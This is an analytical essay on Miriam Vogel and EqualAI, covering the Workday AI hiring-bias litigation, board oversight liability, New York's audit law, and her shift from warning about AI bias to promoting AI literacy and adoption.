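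Lin allowed more claims to proceed on 22 June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California's discrimination law could apply to Workday even when both the applicants and the jobs were outside the state, because the company allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people by using signs of disability such as gaps in employment, the same fault as in the retailer example. Workday denies the allegations and says it rigorously tests its products under a responsible AI programme. The programme hasn't ended the lawsuit, although its records may help Workday later.

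More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, arguing that there was no evidence its AI had scored or screened most of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday also argued that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data didn't include it. It added that the plaintiffs reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. If that comparison holds up, it will be hard to show that the software caused the rejections. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

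Eccles and Vogel wrote that there was "no question" that litigation over AI harms would become more common. *Mobley* fits that forecast and extends the risk to companies that sell AI as well as those that use it. However, Claims Journal reported that there had still been little litigation over employers' use of AI in hiring, possibly because applicants often don't know when employers use it. If applicants never find out that AI harmed them, the law can't put much pressure on the company responsible.

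### Whether directors have had to pay

The forecast about directors has done worse. In *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) reported on 14 May that no Delaware court had yet decided a Caremark claim about AI. Jessica Lewis, a WilmerHale lawyer, says in the playbook that boards which assess their governance and learn about AI now "will meet Delaware's oversight standards". That is too confident when no court has applied those standards to AI.

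Recent cases about other risks show how hard such claims are to win. The first Caremark case to reach trial, against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, finished its evidence phase in March 2026 after more than a decade of litigation. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said that testimony about the company's reporting system had troubled the court, but called proof of bad faith "seemingly insurmountable". *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) reported that on 13 August a judge dismissed a claim against Boeing's directors and officers over the panel that blew off one of its planes in January 2024. If shareholders can't get a claim to trial after such a public safety failure, directors are unlikely to pay much over a biased hiring tool unless they knew about it.

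Directors can still cost their company money without losing in court. *Duty of Oversight* (2026), an article on TheCorporateCounsel.net, notes that an oversight suit over safety at Boeing ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind. Shareholders have also begun to sue over AI. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a derivative suit claiming that the directors of Google's parent company ignored warnings about unlawful AI training. The suit concerns copyright and biometric data, not discrimination.

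Investors have had more success with complaints about what companies say. In August 2026 a federal judge let part of an investor case against CVS Health go ahead over claims that the company had misrepresented the effects of its AI use, according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*. The playbook tells boards to check that their companies don't exaggerate what their AI can do. The 2022 article said little about this danger.

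### Audit laws and federal policy

Eccles and Vogel told companies that audits might soon be compulsory, and pointed to a bill that the New York City Council had passed. That bill became Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. It bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless the tools have had an independent bias audit within the previous year. Employers must also publish a summary comparing results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law doesn't require audits to compare results by age, so an employer could comply with it and still face a claim like Mobley's.

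New York City's law has been a disappointing test of compulsory audits. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day, but a penalty matters only if the city looks for violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

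Eccles and Vogel also expected federal regulators to become stricter, citing plans by the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The EEOC had supported Mobley's case, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims because Congress wrote them into employment law, which the president can't change by order.

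Some states have become stricter. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Companies that operate nationwide therefore still have reason to test their AI tools, but the pressure to do so now comes mainly from states and private lawsuits.

### Is voluntary governance enough?

A company can sign EqualAI's pledge, pay membership dues and send an executive on its course without showing any outsider that the company's AI is fair. EqualAI depends on those dues, so it has little incentive to expose a member that breaks the pledge. The pledge also gives a rejected applicant no right to see an audit or appeal a decision. On this view, the pledge may do harm by making an untested system look safe.

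Vogel has never presented pledges as a replacement for law. When Sheppard Mullin (2021) signed, the firm said that EqualAI also sought regulatory and legislative solutions, and the Harvard article treated voluntary audits as preparation for compulsory ones. Her best reply is that governance helps a company obey the law and defend itself, while the penalties come from lawsuits and regulators. She said in a 2026 interview, Partnership on AI's *5 Questions with EqualAI's President & CEO Miriam Vogel*, that "strong and well-communicated governance serves as the best defense".

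New York's experience partly supports this reply, since a compulsory audit also achieves little when nobody enforces it. A company that wants to find its own faults may look harder than one trying to satisfy an inspector. But the reply holds only if companies expect someone to catch them. With few lawsuits over hiring tools, weaker federal enforcement and no ruling against directors over AI, many could reasonably decide that the risk is small.

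As an example of success, Vogel told Partnership on AI about a company that had named people responsible for each AI system and planned how to report problems. When a competitor had a serious incident, the company could quickly answer questions from its board, investors and regulators. Vogel didn't name the company, and her story shows that it was well prepared to explain itself, but not that its systems treated people fairly. EqualAI could meet more of the objection by making members publish their audit results, including the bad ones, but its board playbook doesn't include that.

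## Fear of AI, AI literacy and the case for adoption

From 2023, Vogel paid growing attention to people who avoid AI. She told Axios in July 2024 that because so many people were afraid of it, the technology might end up "only benefiting a small, homogenous group". She proposes AI literacy as the remedy, and EqualAI has promoted it through a dedicated initiative since January 2025. She continued to warn about discrimination, but less prominently.

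### Her interviews as NAIAC chair

In the summer of 2023, seven large technology companies promised the Biden administration they would reduce the risks of AI. On 18 August, in Washington AI Network's *Episode 2* (2023), Vogel told the journalist Tammy Haddad that the promises were "just a start". She said they dealt mainly with future, more powerful systems, while AI already in use could discriminate in decisions about jobs, loans and medical diagnoses.

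Her best example was cancer screening, where some AI tools had success rates of 88% or higher. She wanted doctors to know which patients that figure applied to. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer tests a tool on 1,000 patients with cancer, 900 of them white men. The tool finds cancer in 810 of the white men (90%) and in 70 of the other 100 patients (70%). Its overall rate is 88%, but it misses cancer three times as often in the other patients as in white men.

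Another of her examples was wrong, or at least out of date. She told Haddad that Siri recognizes women's speech less well than men's, but Koenecke and colleagues had found in 2020 that speech recognition systems transcribed women more accurately on average.

Vogel mostly asked the government to use powers and documents it already had. She praised the EEOC and the Justice Department for warning employers that disability law applied to their AI, and wanted the Justice Department to get more money and expertise for such cases. She hoped Congress would build on NIST's risk management framework. She also backed the National AI Research Resource, a proposed federal programme to support academic research that would cost $2.6 billion over about five years. Citing Jack Clark of Anthropic, she said British spending plans, scaled up to the size of the US economy, would come to $9.9 billion.

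She left it to companies to adopt the practices she had recommended to boards and to tell the public what each system was for and whom they had tested it on. She said official seals of approval would come "eventually", but companies shouldn't wait for them. She hoped people would come to trust AI, but said it "needs to deserve our trust".

Vogel linked regulation to public trust in *Policy and Practice with Miriam Vogel*, an episode of the podcast Pondering AI that probably dates from spring 2024. Its host, Kimberly Nevala, works for SAS, an EqualAI member. Vogel said people board planes and drive on public roads because common standards make both reasonably safe, and that regulation could do the same for AI. She also told companies that under civil rights law "the user is the one who will be found liable", and that they couldn't rely on the developer to protect them. This was good advice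 for employers, but it understated the legal risk to developers. The EEOC supported Derek Mobley's case against Workday, which sells hiring software, and a judge let it proceed in 2024.

Neither interview covers human extinction. When Haddad asked about national security, Vogel named defence and health care as the highest-stakes areas and asked where a human would fit into an automated weapons system. On elections, she worried about deepfakes, such as a fabricated video of Ukraine's President Zelensky surrendering.

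Her committee, NAIAC, did address the subject in *On AI and Existential Risk* (October 2023), warning that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks" or crowd out discussion of AI's benefits. The statement is the committee's rather than Vogel's, though it matches the priorities she gave Haddad. A person could accept it and still think the extreme risks are very serious.

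Vogel came closest to giving her own view in the Axios interview, where she listed "Humans will not survive" among the fears she hears. She replied that humanity had been through "inflection points" before and that each time "humans have prevailed". This is a poor argument about extinction, because people can only look back on events that humanity survived.

### The Daily Caller's criticism

In 2023 the Daily Caller News Foundation, a US news service, criticised Vogel's call for government action in *Biden AI Chair Champions Regulation And Mandated Gov Intervention For ‘Inclusivity’*. The article quoted an interview she gave to the European New School of Digital Studies on 28 June. No recording or transcript of that interview has turned up, so the headline can only be compared with the quotes in the article.

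The headline is partly fair. Vogel said that the role of government and civil society was "to mandate what the expectations are", but inclusivity came last in her list of aims, after opportunity, jobs and education. She may have been using "mandate" loosely, since civil society groups can't pass laws, and she didn't say what a law should require. She added that "we also need industry playing a role". Seven weeks later she told Haddad that legislation was needed to ensure "safety and inclusivity", so inclusion was one of her reasons for wanting government action, though not the only one.

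The article relied on the headline and Vogel's record of work against bias, and didn't argue that such rules would do harm. A better objection is that nobody could enforce a duty to be inclusive without defining it. Vogel admitted the difficulty to Nevala, asking "Diversity of whom, and for whom, and for what?" She wanted government and nonprofits to help companies answer those questions.

### Why fear of AI worried her

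According to Generation AI's podcast *Beyond Black Mirror* (2023), Vogel was concerned by July 2023 that references to films and television such as *Blade Runner* and *Black Mirror* gave people inaccurate perceptions of AI. A year later, in the Axios interview, she argued that fear of AI was itself harmful.

Vogel argues that most people are afraid of AI, so they don't try it. The benefits then go to the few who do, and people who worry about being left behind make this more likely by staying away. She adds that if more communities take part, "our AI will be better". This extends her earlier case for diverse teams from the people who build AI to the people who use it.

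Her evidence for the first two steps was that most of the friends and family she asked had never tried ChatGPT, and most of the others had used it only once. But those who had used it once had already got past any fear of trying it, and they may have stopped because they found it useless or unreliable. Axios raised both possibilities, noting that many people had yet to find a good reason to use generative AI and that companies kept releasing faulty products.

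Vogel also said that audiences often didn't know they had used AI 15 times before entering the room. She was probably thinking of tools such as navigation apps, which she often uses as examples. Fear hadn't kept these people from benefiting from AI. Her argument therefore applies mainly to tools that people must choose to use, such as chatbots, and to the jobs and pay that may depend on using them well.

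People may also avoid AI at work for reasons other than fear. A roofer may have no task for it, and a translator may have found that fixing its mistakes takes longer than doing the work from scratch. A short course could help an office clerk who is afraid of looking foolish, but the translator needs a better product and the roofer needs nothing. A survey to test Vogel's argument would have to ask people why they don't use AI, then check whether those who said they were afraid began using it after training.

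### From a podcast series to a national campaign

EqualAI (2025) announced that the literacy initiative would include a podcast series, an online collection of teaching materials, workshops and meetings of experts. Rosalind Wiseman, whose book *Queen Bees and Wannabes* inspired the film *Mean Girls*, would co-host the podcast. EqualAI said the initiative reflected its commitment to "broader AI adoption", and Vogel said AI's potential depended on how well people were prepared "to understand and use it properly".

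In November 2025 EqualAI and Heartland Forward brought together about 60 local and state leaders in Chattanooga, Tennessee, according to EqualAI's *AI Literacy Series Ep. 14*. Vogel's article about the event, published on 9 December, gives her fullest definition of AI literacy. It doesn't require anyone to become a computer scientist, but it includes knowing when AI is in use, questioning its output, understanding risks such as loss of privacy, and applying it to everyday work.

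The article adds a danger that the Axios interview barely touched. Vogel describes "two equally harmful paths": avoiding AI and using it blindly. People who avoid it miss out on education and better jobs, she argues, while people who use it blindly risk errors, over-reliance and legal liability. She gives no evidence that the two are equally harmful, and the harm often falls on different people. Someone who avoids AI mostly loses their own opportunities, but a client may also suffer when their lawyer files a brief citing a case that ChatGPT invented, an example Haddad mentioned in 2023.

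The polls Vogel cites show ignorance and curiosity more than fear. Citing the pollster Ipsos, she says that 74% of Americans familiar with AI have little or no knowledge of generative AI tools and that 55% of people nationwide are at least somewhat interested in learning more. She also quotes Heartland Forward's president, who said the organisation's own polling showed that interest in learning about AI had doubled in a year, from 34% to 68%. If interest is rising this quickly, a shortage of time, teaching or broadband may hold people back more than fear does. Vogel mentions time and broadband herself, asking how shift workers and rural communities will keep up.

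She is less convincing on jobs. "AI does not replace us; it amplifies us," she writes. Suppose a firm employs ten bookkeepers and AI lets each do twice as much. Unless the firm finds more work, perhaps by cutting its prices, it needs only five. A bookkeeper who learns to use AI has a better chance of being one of the five, but if all ten learn, five still lose their jobs. Her argument is therefore sound advice for an individual but a weak answer to the fear of replacement she described to Axios.

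EqualAI expanded the campaign in 2026. It held an event with Arizona State University and, in May, hosted Acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling. It also planned a national summit for 15 September, according to Georgetown Law's *Preparing America for the AI Economy* (2026). On *In AI We Trust?*, Vogel interviewed Taylor Stockton of the Labor Department about its AI literacy framework and a course that workers can take by text message. The course could reach shift workers, whom Vogel had written about, more directly than a meeting of 60 leaders could.

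In 2024 Vogel told Axios that states control American education, but that Washington could set standards and that failing to do so was "malpractice". In July 2026 California launched its own statewide scheme, which awards people a small credential in AI literacy (San Diego State University, *California launches first-in-the-nation AI literacy initiative with SDSU leadership*, 2026).

### Does literacy raise trust or lower it?

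Vogel calls AI literacy a "foundation for building trust in AI systems", but she also wants people to question what those systems produce. The two aims can conflict. Suppose a shop owner uses a chatbot to draft advertisements, which she can easily check, and to answer tax questions, which it gets wrong one time in five. A good AI literacy course would bring her trust in the chatbot closer to its real accuracy, so she should use it less for tax questions but may feel happier using it for advertisements.

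By that standard, broader adoption is the wrong measure of success, because someone who sensibly refuses a bad tool would count as a failure. Vogel seems to accept this, since she replied "Absolutely" when Nevala said that literacy should help people decide when not to engage with AI. However, her Heartland Forward article has no figures on whether training changed anyone's trust or judgement, so it doesn't show which way literacy works in practice.

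Her comparison with flying also suggests that trust doesn't depend on literacy. Passengers trust airlines because accidents are rare and regulators investigate them, though few could explain how a wing works. If AI became as dependable as air travel, the public would need much less training to use it safely.

Other critics doubt the concept of AI literacy itself. Data & Society's *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026) argued that "there is little agreement about what AI literacy actually means" or how it will help people. The research institute prefers to treat AI as a part of civic life in which people have rights and can act together. A year earlier, EqualAI had announced the institute's founder, danah boyd, as a guest on its literacy podcast.

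The criticism is strongest where other people use AI to make decisions. An applicant who never learns that software scored her CV can't question its output, however much she knows about AI. She needs a right to be told and a way to appeal, or an employer who tested the software properly. Vogel's governance work addresses the employer's part. Her article acknowledges that people rarely see how AI affects decisions about their health care and finances, but she then promises mostly better jobs and higher pay from AI literacy.

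### Trust as a business argument

In 2023 Vogel said that AI must deserve trust. While promoting her 2025 book, *Governing the Machine*, she stressed the value of trust to companies. "People will not use it if they're not trusting it," she told Haddad in Washington AI Network's *Miriam Vogel Discusses New Book ‘Governing the Machine’* (2025). She said companies were seeing disappointing returns on AI because they had not put governance in place, and called governance "an accelerant for innovation". She similarly said on the podcast POLITICO Tech that the industry's profits depended partly on ground rules.

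Governance could well help, since an employee may be more willing to use an AI tool if the company has tested it and said who is responsible for mistakes. But a company can also lose money on AI because the tool is poor or nobody has reorganised the work around it. To support her claim, Vogel would need to compare returns at similar companies with and without good governance, but she offered no such comparison.

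Her figures on lawsuits also need care. In 2023 she told Haddad that she thought AI litigation had increased a hundredfold in the previous year, but in November 2025 she described a sixfold increase over six years. She gave no source for either figure, and they can't both be right unless the number of cases fell sharply in between. The upward trend is still plausible, since she could point to many recent copyright cases.

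In the same 2025 interview, she criticised companies that talk about layoffs without explaining what they are doing for their staff. She also argued that the United States could stay ahead of China by keeping its reputation for trustworthy products.

In 2026 Vogel took the business case further, telling Partnership on AI that governance would become "competitive infrastructure" and that customers respond to signs of it, such as transparency and accountability. This argument is riskier than her 2023 position because a company can display those signs without having a system that works.

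### A change of emphasis or of belief?

The clearest evidence that Vogel's public message has changed is how EqualAI and event organisers describe her work. When EqualAI (2020) announced its pledge to reduce bias, it urged companies to go beyond statements supporting Black Lives Matter. The Marketing Science Institute, which helped organise a conference where she spoke in May 2023, still gave bias as the reason EqualAI existed. Later descriptions focus on AI adoption instead.

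| Date | Source | EqualAI's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | EqualAI | Reducing unconscious bias in AI |
| 2023 | Marketing Science Institute | "Created to reduce unconscious bias" and promote responsible governance |
| January 2025 | EqualAI | Governance that fosters innovation and enables responsible adoption |
| 2025 | DC Bar | "Created to help companies" and others govern AI, in support of innovation and broader adoption |
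| After October 2025 | ASU+GSV Summit | Broader adoption through literacy, and governance that fosters innovation |

The second and fourth rows give different reasons why EqualAI was created. LivePerson's 2018 launch announcement supports the earlier version, so the DC Bar biography gives a later purpose as the reason for EqualAI's founding.

Her podcast changed in a similar way. An older description on Apple Podcasts promised answers to a "big question" in ethical AI, and one episode was about whether civil rights could survive the age of AI. The current description mentions governance and literacy. Her Heartland Forward article doesn't use the words "bias" or "discrimination". She warns in it that AI could widen social and geographic divides, which is still a concern about inequality, but the main remedy is now for people to learn new skills, whereas in her early civil rights articles it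 was for companies to change.

Vogel told Axios that EqualAI had always been "AI net positive". An undated copy of EqualAI's earlier mission page uses nearly the same phrase, but adds that AI would help people "only if we are careful" to keep it from spreading discrimination. In a February 2019 letter, Vogel wrote that AI products "make our lives easier and better" and that AI could be useful for sorting CVs, provided the software didn't screen out women and minorities (EqualAI, 2019). She was therefore hopeful about AI from her first weeks in the job, though these documents don't show what EqualAI's founders thought before she arrived.

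The 2019 letter was more open to rejecting some uses of AI, inviting readers to consider which technologies needed "further reflection" and what limits to ask government to impose. In 2024 she told Nevala that "abstinence is not an option" for companies and school districts, and her 2025 article names no use of AI that people should reject. But EqualAI's 2026 playbook advises boards to decide before launch whether to go ahead with a system at all.

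This looks like a change of emphasis. Vogel told Axios that EqualAI had begun by warning enthusiasts about AI's hazards and that she now concentrated more on calming fears while still explaining the risks. No statement has turned up that would show a change of belief, such as one that AI bias had become a minor problem or that her early warnings were mistaken. Her podcast still covers harms, including an episode in March 2026 on AI companions and children's mental health.

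The reasons for the change are less certain, but ChatGPT's release in November 2022 fits better than commercial interest or politics. It gave the public an AI tool that they could choose to use or avoid, and Vogel told Axios that she now wanted to stem growing fears about generative AI. EqualAI's members would gain from wider adoption, but commercial interest alone doesn't explain the timing, because a company that sold AI founded the organisation in 2018, when its stated aim was to fight bias. President Trump's hostility to diversity programmes may have influenced the wording of later biographies, but it can't have started the change, which Vogel announced six months before he returned to office.
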